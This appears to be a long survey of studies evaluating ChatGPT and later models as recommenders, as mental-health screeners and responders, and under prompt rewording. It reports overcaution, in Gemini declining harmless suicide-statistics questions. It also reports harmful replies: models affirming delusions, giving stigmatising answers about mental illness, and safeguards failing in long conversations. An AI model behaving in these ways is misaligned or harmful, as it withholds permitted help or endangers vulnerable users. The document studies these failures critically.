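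The team again had to match ChatGPT's titles to the catalogue. A simple program had confused *Zombieland* with its sequel and missed the novel *1Q84*, which the dataset spelled "IQ84". The team built a stricter matching procedure, passed the hardest cases to a small language model, and removed repeated titles and titles outside the catalogue. For an earlier version of GPT-3.5, the new procedure raised the NDCG on books from 0.057 to 0.062 and hardly changed the other two scores, so matching errors can't account for much of the results below.

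| NDCG at 10 | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random suggestions | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Most popular items | 0.009 | 0.101 | 0.149 |
| Best conventional system | 0.048 | 0.315 | 0.283 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 0.067 | 0.245 | 0.148 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 0.093 | 0.283 | 0.182 |
| *Records per person* | *9* | *27* | *70* |

GPT-4 scored almost twice as high as the best conventional system on books, but 10% lower on music and 36% lower on films. On films, GPT-3.5 did no better than recommending the same popular titles to everyone. All the ChatGPT scores are far above random, so the chance-level result from the Beauty records does not hold for recommendation in general. People also write at greater length online about books, artists and films than about a specific beauty product, such as a particular hot air brush.

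The last row, calculated here from the dataset sizes, suggests that the order changes because the conventional systems had more data to learn from in some datasets than in others. ChatGPT did best against them where they had the least. Di Palma and colleagues offer much the same explanation, and also suggest that ChatGPT's training text may contain more about books than about films. Three datasets are too few to separate the two explanations. ChatGPT may also have seen the film ratings during training, and *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that such exposure can raise or lower recommendation scores.

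If a lack of records helps ChatGPT, it should also do well with new users. The team looked separately at people with at most ten recorded items, and ChatGPT scored highest in all three areas. The book group had 280 people, and GPT-4 scored 0.054 against 0.035 for the best conventional system. The film group had only 13 people, and GPT-4 led by five correct suggestions to three, judging from the reported precision.

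Even the best result on books looks poor in absolute terms. Fewer than 3 in 100 of GPT-4's suggestions were among the hidden books. Many of the others may have been good, but the records can't show how many.

Besides accuracy, the range of books recommended matters to a bookshop and its customers. GPT-4's suggestions covered 1,004 of the 2,234 books, while one of the conventional systems covered 2,141. A follow-up from the same university, *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026), notes that most studies of ChatGPT as a recommender have neglected such matters in favour of accuracy.

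### Reordering a shortlist in 2026

Di Palma and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to reorder lists that simpler methods had produced, and it improved them in all three areas. Large services often use a fast system to pick a shortlist and a slower one to put it in order. In *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, Lyu and Xia (2026) tested current models on the ordering step, again with Amazon records. They gave the models descriptions of each shopper's last ten items and of 20 to 200 candidate products, one of which the shopper had chosen next.

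The other products were the ones that SASRec, a widely used trained recommender, had ranked highest for that shopper. This makes the test harder for the language models than Liu and colleagues' version, and harder still for SASRec, because the wrong answers are the products it had ranked highest. With 20 candidates, SASRec scored at most 0.096 in NDCG at 10, while a random order would score 0.227. This disadvantage disappears with 200 candidates, because the researchers included only shoppers for whom SASRec had ranked the right product in its top 200, so the longest list is the same as SASRec's top 200.

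| NDCG at 10, 200 candidates | Films and TV | Video games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| SASRec | 0.096 | 0.081 | 0.082 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.183 |

GPT-6 Sol matched SASRec on films and television, did 50% better on video games and did more than twice as well on books. The smaller GPT-6 Luna did worse than SASRec on all three. With 100 candidates, as in the 2023 test, GPT-6 Sol scored between 0.140 and 0.225, which is three to five times chance level. The early ChatGPT had failed to reach chance level. GPT-6 Sol took six to nine seconds to rank 200 products, which is slow for a web page.

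The order of the candidates still matters, at least for some systems. Lyu and Xia shuffled lists of 20 films and TV products for two services that choose among given options, Jev and OpenAI's Decisions, which ran on GPT-6 Luna. They then compared the results for different orders of the same list. The right product moved into or out of the top ten in 35% of comparisons for Decisions and 27% for Jev. Random choice would have produced such a change half the time. The average scores hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed the problem. Lyu and Xia did not run this check on GPT-6 Sol.

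### Where trained systems still lead

Other comparisons from 2026 are less favourable to general language models. *SRBench*, a benchmark by Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), compared eight language models with five trained recommenders. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the best trained system had the right film in its top five 9.7% of the time, and the best language model, Claude Sonnet 4, did so 3.3% of the time. Trained systems also led on beauty products, but Grok-3 led on Yelp's business reviews, with 8.2% against 3.0%.

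These results are weak evidence about whether the models understood people's tastes, because the models had to answer with catalogue numbers. The published prompt listed the numbers and descriptions of the items in a person's history, but not those of the rest of the catalogue, so a model had no way to know the number of a film the person had not already seen. The trained systems had learned the numbers during training. A fairer test would accept titles, as both of the 2023 studies did.

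*Rushes* (2026) reports a closer result on 8,293 recorded choices. GPT-5 predicted 34.2% of them from a person's history, about the same as SASRec (34.1%), while matrix factorisation predicted 37.7%. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by less than one percentage point, so a stronger language model helped little on this task.

The Reddit requests are closest to how people use a chatbot, because each person describes what they want in words, such as "mindbending sci-fi like Arrival, not action-heavy". Li, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 only the request. For each person who replied to the request, they measured the share of that person's titles that appeared in the model's first 20 suggestions. They compared GPT-5.6 with simple baselines and with Qwen3.5 2B, a small open model they had trained on earlier requests and replies.

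| Share of suggested titles found, top 20 | Films | Books | Music artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular titles | 2.8% | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour method | 15.9% | 21.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6, instruction only | 22.6% | 23.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on replies | 22.5% | 30.2% | 14.5% |

GPT-5.6 matched the small trained model on films, fell behind it on books, and did slightly worse on music than a fixed list of popular artists. Larger trained models did better still, scoring up to 26.6% on films. A service with thousands of past requests and replies therefore still gains from training its own model, even a small one. If it has no such records, it can get useful film and book suggestions from a general chatbot.

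## Mental-health tests, from labelled posts to conversations

In 2023 several teams tested whether ChatGPT could recognise stress, depression or suicide risk in a person's writing. Most had it label social-media posts, and some had it rate the danger in a written case description. Neither task involves replying to a person in distress, which researchers tested mainly in later work. Reports often treat the three as one ability, although a system can do well on one and badly on another.

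### Labelling posts

In *Evaluation of ChatGPT for NLP-based Mental Health Applications*, Lamichhane (2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo to classify Reddit posts. The stress and depression tests had two classes each, and the suicidality test had five, including suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) and suicide attempt.

| Task | Always the commonest class | ChatGPT | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
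| Depression | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Suicidality, five classes | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The scores are F1 scores, and those of the trained systems come from earlier papers. The first column is the baseline. In the depression data, 1,293 of 1,841 posts, or 70%, are in the depression class. A program that always answered "depression" would have a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1 for that class, giving an F1 of 0.83. Its F1 for the other class would be 0. Lamichhane's scores weight each class by its size, so the program's overall score would be 0.70 × 0.83 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.58. The published baseline is 0.60, probably because errors kept some posts out of the test.

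The choice of average matters a great deal here. If a paper reported F1 for the depression class alone, 0.86 would be barely better than the 0.83 from labelling every post as depression without reading it.

On suicidality, ChatGPT scored about twice the baseline but still did poorly. Its recall, averaged equally over the five classes, was 0.33, whereas always giving the same answer would score 0.20. It put most posts in the ideation class. The trained system also chose that class most often, which led Lamichhane to suspect that the boundaries between the classes are unclear.

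### Where the labels come from

None of the labels in these three tests is a diagnosis. The depression label records only which Reddit forum a post came from. Someone may post in a depression forum about a relative, and a person with depression may post in an unrelated forum.

The stress data appear to be Dreaddit, which has the same number of posts. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (Hanafi, Saad and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers read five-sentence segments and marked each as stressed, not stressed or "can't tell". The creators then discarded the "can't tell" segments and those on which the workers disagreed. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed the hardest cases, so a system would probably do worse on ordinary posts. Some remaining labels are debatable. In one post marked "not stressed", the writer mentions having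 anxiety, often asks a friend whether she is angry, and makes an excuse to avoid a trip with her.

Of the three sets of labels, those for suicidality came from the most expert annotators. Four practising psychiatrists assigned them to 500 Reddit users, following a standard severity scale. But they saw only the posts and could not ask the users questions, such as how long the feelings had lasted. Hanafi and colleagues dropped the dataset because some users had one post and others more than a hundred. They also avoided most datasets labelled by forum, because nobody had checked whether the individual posts showed signs of illness.

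### A word counter that did equally well

*Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* (Amin, Cambria and Schuller, 2023) shows how much forum labels can make a system look better than it is. The researchers asked ChatGPT to guess whether the writers of 496 Reddit posts had "a suicide tendency". Posts from a suicide-support forum or a depression forum counted as positive, and those from a forum for teenagers counted as negative. A post by someone who was depressed but had no thoughts of suicide therefore counted as positive.

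ChatGPT got 92.7% right, the same as a bag-of-words model, which counts the words in a post and ignores their order. RoBERTa, the fine-tuned language model, got 97.4%. RoBERTa and the bag-of-words model had trained on about 138,000 posts from the same forums, so ChatGPT did well to match one of them without that training. But if counting words is enough to get 92.7% right, the forums must differ a lot in vocabulary, and a high score is weak evidence that a system can recognise suicide risk.

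Amin and colleagues also report recall averaged over the two classes. Together with the accuracy, it allows only one set of error counts for each system:

| System | Positive posts missed, of 165 | False alarms, of 331 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22 | 14 |
| Bag of words | 24 | 12 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 4 | 9 |

RoBERTa's accuracy was less than five percentage points higher, but the difference in missed posts was much larger. Missed posts matter most if the aim is to find people who need help.

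### Harder labels and better prompts

In *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with MentalRoBERTa, an existing version of RoBERTa adapted to mental-health texts. The scores are F1 scores weighted by class size. For the middle column, the prompt told ChatGPT to consider the writer's emotions and included examples written by doctoral students in psychology.

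| Task | ChatGPT, instruction only | ChatGPT, emotions and examples | MentalRoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, Reddit | 82.41 | 84.22 | 94.23 |
| Depression, Twitter | 56.31 | 61.63 | 69.71 |
| Stress, Reddit | 71.79 | 75.38 | 81.76 |
| Which condition, Twitter | 33.30 | 43.95 | 89.01 |
| Cause of stress | 54.05 | 63.56 | 68.44 |
| Cause of depression or suicidal thoughts | 33.85 | 45.99 | 47.62 |

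Examples helped on every task, and on the last one they almost closed the gap. ChatGPT did worst at identifying which of several conditions a tweet showed. Yang and colleagues suggest that slang and hashtags confused it. That can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT slightly outscored RoBERTa in Amin and colleagues' test of sentiment in equally untidy tweets.

The stress score of 71.79 is close to Lamichhane's 0.73, but Yang and colleagues got it by asking whether the writer was likely to suffer from "very severe" stress. With "any" instead of "very severe", the score fell to 53.10. On the Reddit depression posts, "any" worked better. The yes-or-no labels don't specify how much stress or depression is enough for a yes, so ChatGPT had to infer the threshold from the prompt.

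Yang and colleagues also had ChatGPT explain its answers, and raters with doctoral-level training scored 163 explanations from 0 to 3. Explanations of correct answers averaged more than 2.5 overall. Explanations of wrong answers were about as fluent, but more than half scored below 1 for reliability. A clinician therefore couldn't spot the mistakes from the quality of the writing.

Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2023), in *ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media*, tested ChatGPT on 172 Reddit users whom annotators had assigned one of four risk levels. They report an F1 of 0.73 for ChatGPT given only an instruction and 0.869 for ALBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on other users from the same dataset. They conclude that ALBERT was clearly better, but the figures don't support such a large gap.

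ChatGPT's reported recall is 1 and its accuracy is 0.88. If it had found every user at every level, its accuracy would also be 1, so the recall and the F1 probably describe only one level. ALBERT's F1 is higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible. The accuracies are easier to compare, and ChatGPT's 0.88 is slightly above ALBERT's 0.865. ChatGPT gave no usable answer for five users, and counting these as errors lowers its accuracy to about 0.85. On this evidence, the two systems performed about equally well.

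### Missed cases and false alarms

F1 gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight, but a missed case may leave someone in danger without help, while a false alarm may waste a clinician's time, distress the person or expose something private. The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what happens next. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but sending them to hospital could do a lot.

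Suppose a missed case costs M, a false alarm costs A, and the probability that a person is at risk is p. Raising an alarm has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + M)

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the risk is above 1%. This policy could be right even if almost all of its alarms were false, but only if the response to an alarm were mild.

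A third option is to leave the case to a person. Ghanadian and colleagues argue that "I do not know" can be better than an unreliable answer. One user in their data had ups and downs, was in therapy and on medication, and slept badly. The annotators judged the risk low. ChatGPT gave no assessment when the prompt contained only an instruction, but answered "high risk" when the prompt included examples. All five users it declined to assess were at the low or moderate risk level, where the definitions are vaguest.

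False alarms also make up a larger share of a system's alarms when real cases are rarer than in the test set. In Amin and colleagues' data, a third of the posts were positive, and 143 of ChatGPT's 157 alarms were correct. Cases are much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the error rates from the Reddit test, a system would correctly flag about 130 of those 150 and wrongly flag about 4,200 other users, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct. The real error rates would differ because conversations are not forum posts, but when cases are this rare, a high score on a test set can't be assumed to carry over to a screening programme. OpenAI makes the same point about its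 own detection, and says that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

### One fictional patient

Elyoseph and Levkovich (2023), in *Beyond human expertise*, gave ChatGPT a description of Jane, a fictional 37-year-old woman who has lost her job and her partner. The description had four versions, which said that she felt she was a burden to others, that she felt isolated, both, or neither. One theory of suicide treats these two feelings as the main warning signs. ChatGPT rated several aspects of Jane's condition from 1 to 7, three times for each version. They compared its average ratings with earlier ones by 379 people trained in mental-health professions in Israel.

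In *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4*, Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023) repeated the test a few months later with an updated GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. The table shows the ratings for the risk of a suicide attempt.

| Version of the case | Professionals | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, May | GPT-4, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feeling | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
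| Isolated | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| A burden | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Both | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The March version of ChatGPT rated the risk too low in all four versions of the case and gave the first three the same rating. About 95% of the professionals rated the most serious version higher than ChatGPT did. The updated GPT-3.5 distinguished the versions a little better but still rated the risk too low in all of them. GPT-4 came close to the professionals' average on all four.

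In March, ChatGPT misjudged how likely Jane was to act on her suicidal thoughts, but it rated her mental pain about as high as the professionals did, or higher. Its ratings for suicidal thoughts were also close to theirs in most versions of her case. GPT-4 corrected the error, but it rated her pain and suicidal thoughts higher than the professionals did, giving her pain the maximum of 7 in the most serious version.

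The professionals are a reasonable standard, but their average can't be checked against a real outcome because Jane is fictional. The professionals also varied so much that two chosen at random would typically differ by more than a point. GPT-4 matched their average for one woman in one situation, which doesn't establish that it can predict suicide attempts. Elyoseph and Levkovich note that clinicians' own methods also predict attempts poorly.

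Results on other cases were less encouraging. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk* (2025) compared chatbots with clinicians on descriptions of military veterans. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most urgent cases too low and the least urgent too high. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, which would avoid missing anyone but would not help clinicians decide whom to admit.

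### Rating other people's replies

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) used another written test in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*. It is a standard questionnaire that presents remarks by people with suicidal thoughts and replies a helper might give. The chatbots rated how appropriate each reply was, and a lower score means closer agreement with experts.

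*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (2026), a review of such studies, lists the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 36.7, ahead of trained mental-health professionals. GPT-4o scored 45.7, about the level of counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about the level of untrained school staff. All three rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did, which would be worrying in a system that had to catch bad advice. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), the press release on the study, says that the researchers did not test how the models interacted with people at risk.

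### Answering questions about suicide

McBain also led a study of the chatbots' own answers, published in the journal *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. The team wrote 30 questions related to suicide, and clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. According to 404 Media, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times in October 2024. They recorded whether each of the 9,000 responses answered the question directly.

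The chatbots' responses matched the clinicians' risk ratings at the two extremes. None gave a direct answer to any question in the highest risk class, and GPT-4o mini and Claude always directly answered those in the lowest. HealthDay reported that for questions in between, the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly from the odds for the lowest-risk questions. Claude's odds of giving a direct answer were about twice those of GPT-4o mini, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of GPT-4o mini's. The study, covered in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), found that all three chatbots needed "further refinement".

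Gemini's reluctance doesn't necessarily make it safer. Some of the questions were about harmless statistics, and refusing to answer them doesn't help a worried relative or a student. The study didn't measure whether an indirect answer was kind or useful. PsyPost also notes that the panel of clinicians was small, that a chatbot might have refused because of a single keyword, and that the team asked isolated questions rather than holding conversations.

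### Replies to symptoms

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) examined how models replied to imagined clients. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, including delusions, suicidal thoughts and mania. Each message came with a question for judging whether a reply was acceptable. For a delusion, for example, the reply had to correct the false belief. The team sent the messages to GPT-4o and several Llama models, both alone and inserted into transcripts of real therapy sessions. They also gave the models instructions summarising good clinical practice, which improved the replies considerably.

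Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, and every model scored below 80%. The models did well on mania and replied appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o replied appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. The usual fault was to sympathise and ask for more without questioning the belief. Five chatbots sold or offered for therapy replied appropriately only about 50% of the time, though each received only ten messages.

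The test used only ten messages, so these percentages can't serve as general failure rates, and Moore and colleagues say they did not intend it as a benchmark. The contrast with the therapists is still informative, because a reply only had to avoid one specific mistake to pass, even if it was otherwise poor.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues described people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence and asked the models questions from a survey of public attitudes, such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Neither did so for a person with ordinary troubles. A chatbot has no workplace or neighbours, so its answers may not reflect how it treats users, but they are a reason to check whether its advice differs for users with these conditions.

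### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI can measure things that outsiders can't, because it sees real conversations. In October 2025 it reported on an update to GPT-5 made with the help of more than 170 clinicians. By OpenAI's automatic grading, 91% of the new model's replies in over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm met its standards, up from 77% for the August version. In conversations involving psychosis or mania, the share rose from 27% to 92%.

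OpenAI chose these conversations because models tended to fail on them, so 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. The company also wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and graded the results. As a partial check, clinicians reviewed replies about suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. But they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures and some of the successes are matters of opinion.

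OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes a remedy in which a separate model writes short notes on earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them when a later request might be dangerous. In tests on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe replies improved by 50%. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

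These are relative gains, and OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind them. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people with an unsafe answer. OpenAI also tested whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse, as too many false alarms would, and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences.

### How far a score carries over

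Moore and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the replies, and checked its grades on 100 of them against those of a mental-health practitioner and a computer scientist. The agreement was almost perfect, yet the same model often failed to write an acceptable reply itself. It could answer a narrow question about whether a reply corrected a false belief, but when it had to write the reply, it wasn't told that the belief needed correcting.

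The two studies led by McBain can be compared more loosely. Of the three chatbots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at rating replies and gave the most direct answers to risky questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was the worst at rating replies and the most reluctant to answer. No one could have predicted from the ratings alone how readily each chatbot would answer.

Labelling posts is further removed from conversation. The system sees a finished text and must choose from a list, whereas in a conversation it can ask what the person means, and the person may reveal the danger only gradually. A low score is some warning, because a system that misses signs of suicidal thinking in posts will probably miss them in conversation too. But a chatbot can treat a sad person well without knowing which label an annotator would choose. A chatbot that converses well may also be a poor screening tool, because screening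 requires applying the same threshold to thousands of people.

### Evidence of benefit

One argument for using chatbots is that care is scarce. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that only 48% of people in the United States who need mental-health care receive it. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Applications* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 23% of people with mental illness had waited more than 12 weeks for face-to-face therapy. Many users would get no help at all without a chatbot, so it would be unfair to compare chatbots only with good therapists.

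Some users report benefits. Moore and colleagues describe a survey of American adults with diagnosed conditions who used language models. Almost half had used them for mental-health support, and more than half of those found it helpful, while 9% had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. In another survey, some users of the companion chatbot Replika said it had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve weight, but they come from people who chose to use a chatbot, and we can't tell from them how the same people would have fared without it.

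The strongest evidence Moore and colleagues found came from a randomised trial of Therabot, a language model fine-tuned on mental-health dialogues. After four weeks, its users improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial's researchers excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians read every message the program sent. The results support a specialised program under close supervision, but provide little evidence about an unsupervised general chatbot used by someone in crisis.

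The most promising screening studies replace annotators' labels with questionnaires that the writers filled in themselves. The 2026 review of screening studies describes one in which GPT-4 read interviews with 51 people and estimated their social anxiety, and its estimates correlated at 0.79 with their questionnaire scores. In another, GPT-3.5 read two weeks of diary entries by 91 people and identified 93% of those who scored above the usual cut-off for depression. The samples are small and a questionnaire is not a diagnosis, but it measures a person's condition more directly than the name of the forum where they posted does.

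The argument against relying on a chatbot concerns what happens when it fails. Guo and colleagues reviewed 40 articles and judged that the risks of clinical use might exceed the benefits. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's death. Moore and colleagues argue that a language model should not replace a therapist, who can arrange for a client to go to hospital and remains responsible for what follows. They are more open to using one to train therapists or give feedback to volunteers, where a person can catch a mistake before it reaches anyone in distress.

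The evidence supports cautious uses of this kind. For instance, a clinic could have a model read patients' diaries and suggest whom to call first, provided that staff still called the others. A mistake would then delay a call but wouldn't deprive anyone of care. The Therabot trial excluded people in acute danger, who have the most to gain from help available at any hour, so it offers no evidence that a chatbot would help them.

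## Experiments that change only the prompt

In several of the early studies, ChatGPT's score rose or fell by ten points or more when the team reworded its request. Often something else had changed as well. Kocoń and colleagues, for instance, had also switched to the official API. A controlled experiment keeps the model version, the test items and the scoring rule the same and changes only the wording or layout of the prompt. The researcher records one score per prompt and calculates the spread:

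spread = highest score − lowest score

An experiment tests prompt sensitivity only if its prompts all ask for the same thing. Yang and colleagues changed the question when they replaced "very severe" stress with "any" stress, so the drop in ChatGPT's score doesn't count as prompt sensitivity.

Here is an invented example with two systems and three prompts that mean the same:

| | System A | System B |
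|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 82% | 76% |
| Prompt 2 | 74% | 78% |
| Prompt 3 | 69% | 77% |
| Average | 75% | 77% |
| Spread | 13 points | 2 points |

A team that used only prompt 1 would report that A is better by six points, and a team that used only prompt 3 would report that B is better by eight, though neither team would have made a mistake. The spread also tends to grow as researchers try more prompts, so it means little unless they say how many they tried.

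### Colons, quotation marks and synonyms

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, which typically had the form "Passage: … Answer: …". They varied capitals, colons, spaces, line breaks and numbering, and kept the instruction and the solved examples the same. On 53 tasks, with ten layouts per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points across several open models. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 points. On one task with four possible answers, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

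GPT-3.5 was less sensitive, but its scores still varied with the prompt's layout. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 layouts per task and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. On a quarter of the tasks, the spread was about 15 points or more. Many of the gaps between ChatGPT and its competitors in the early studies were smaller than that.

Layout also affected which model scored higher. The study compared two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under another layout 14% of the time.

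Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write new versions, checked these by hand, and kept about 5,000 for 25 tasks. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, the rankings of 16 models under different instructions agreed only weakly. On 15 harder tasks the agreement was moderate to strong. One model ranked first on a task with one instruction and ninth with another, but the researchers had picked out the two instructions whose rankings disagreed most. Around 200 instructions per task make roughly 20,000 possible pairs, so the overall agreement is better evidence of how much wording matters than the most extreme pair.

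A smaller test by Mizrahi and colleagues included GPT-3.5-Turbo itself. Again, they chose these examples because the differences were large:

| Instruction | First version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the length of two words and say which is longer | 4% | 70%, with quotation marks around the words |
| Say which of two words has more letters | 55% | 24%, with quotation marks around the words |
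| Create a word that excludes a given letter | 81% | 42%, with "term" instead of "word" |

Quotation marks helped with one wording and hurt with another, so no simple rule about using them would have worked. The 4% is suspiciously low, since choosing between two words at random would give about 50%. Either GPT-3.5-Turbo consistently picked the shorter word or, more likely, it often wrote something that the scoring program didn't accept.

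### Two studies of translation prompts

In *How to Design Translation Prompts for ChatGPT*, Gao, Wang and Hou (2023) took the prompt that Jiao and colleagues had chosen from three candidates and compared it with prompts that also named both languages or the kind of text, with or without a grammatical label for every word. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over three samples of 50 sentences.

| Direction | Google | DeepL | ChatGPT, plain prompt | ChatGPT, best of five prompts |
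|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 54.75 | 53.87 | 45.03 | 47.11 |
| French to English | 49.66 | 50.09 | 44.86 | 50.18 |
| English to Spanish | 23.49 | 23.62 | 23.00 | 23.92 |
| Spanish to English | 25.32 | 26.74 | 25.42 | 27.10 |
| French to Spanish | 22.48 | 21.68 | 21.33 | 22.58 |
| Spanish to French | 26.89 | 29.55 | 26.20 | 26.66 |

ChatGPT had the highest score in none of the six directions with the plain prompt, but in four of them with the best of five prompts. This is the same reversal as in the invented example, but the case for ChatGPT is weak. All four leads are under half a point, and the last column combines results from three different prompts, with the best one for each direction chosen after the fact on the same sentences that produced the scores.

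Even the largest gain, from 44.86 to 50.18 BLEU on French to English, depends on the measure. The plain prompt did slightly better on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference.

Gao and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT false information about the text. Averaged across news, shopping, social media and conversation, the plain prompt scored 32.65 BLEU, the prompt that named the right kind of text scored 35.57, and the prompt that named the wrong kind scored 33.80. Correct information therefore helped, but some of the gain over the plain prompt came from something else, perhaps the different wording.

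*Prompting ChatGPT for Translation* (He, 2024) tested ideas from the training of human translators. GPT-4 translated a popular science article into Chinese with four prompts, and four university lecturers graded the results without knowing which translations came from a machine.

| Translation | BLEU | COMET | Lecturers' overall grade, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 4.03 | 0.8233 | 4.5 |
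| Full brief on readers, purpose and publication | 3.31 | 0.8224 | 4.5 |
| "You are a professional popular science author" | 3.90 | 0.8247 | 5.5 |
| "You are a professional popular science translator" | 7.89 | 0.8296 | 5.75 |
| Published human translation | – | – | 7.5 |

Telling ChatGPT that it was a translator nearly doubled its BLEU score but barely changed its COMET score, and none of the differences that He tested across the article's 66 segments was statistically significant. The lecturers slightly preferred the translator prompt, but four people grading one article can't establish that it works in general. The brief, which a client would give a human translator, brought no visible benefit.

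### How much of the spread comes from the scoring

Rewording a prompt can change the form of a correct answer, and a strict scoring program may then mark it wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies arose this way.

One study tested seven models on the same questions with 12 different prompts and scored the answers in two ways. The first, which is the usual method for multiple-choice questions, compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options and ignores any written reply. This can mislead when the model would have begun its reply with "I have chosen option B", because "B" is then an unlikely first word. In the second method, another language model read the question and judged whether the written reply matched the recorded answer.

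On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of the open model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across the prompts of 28 points under the first method and 0.5 points under the second. The twelve scores under the second method were therefore all within about 2.5 points of each other. The second method also made the rankings of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the ordinary scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave nearly the same result. The problem is therefore crude scoring programs, not automatic scoring in general.

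Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) show the same effect more directly in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* by rescoring the same replies. Five small open models averaged 80% on ARC-Challenge with ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, their average fell to 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program read only the first character, and the replies now began with words such as "Let" or "Looking". When a program searched the same replies for a stated final answer, the average was 76%. Having the models add a single letter after their reasoning raised it to 81%.

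This is strong evidence that a large spread can come entirely from the scoring. Scoring probably accounts for part of the 56-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, since their program checked whether the reply began with the expected answer. It explains much less of the spread in early studies where researchers read the replies or cleaned them up. Kocoń and colleagues extracted labels from full sentences, so wordy replies alone can't explain the 20-point difference between their best and worst prompts for Polish reviews.

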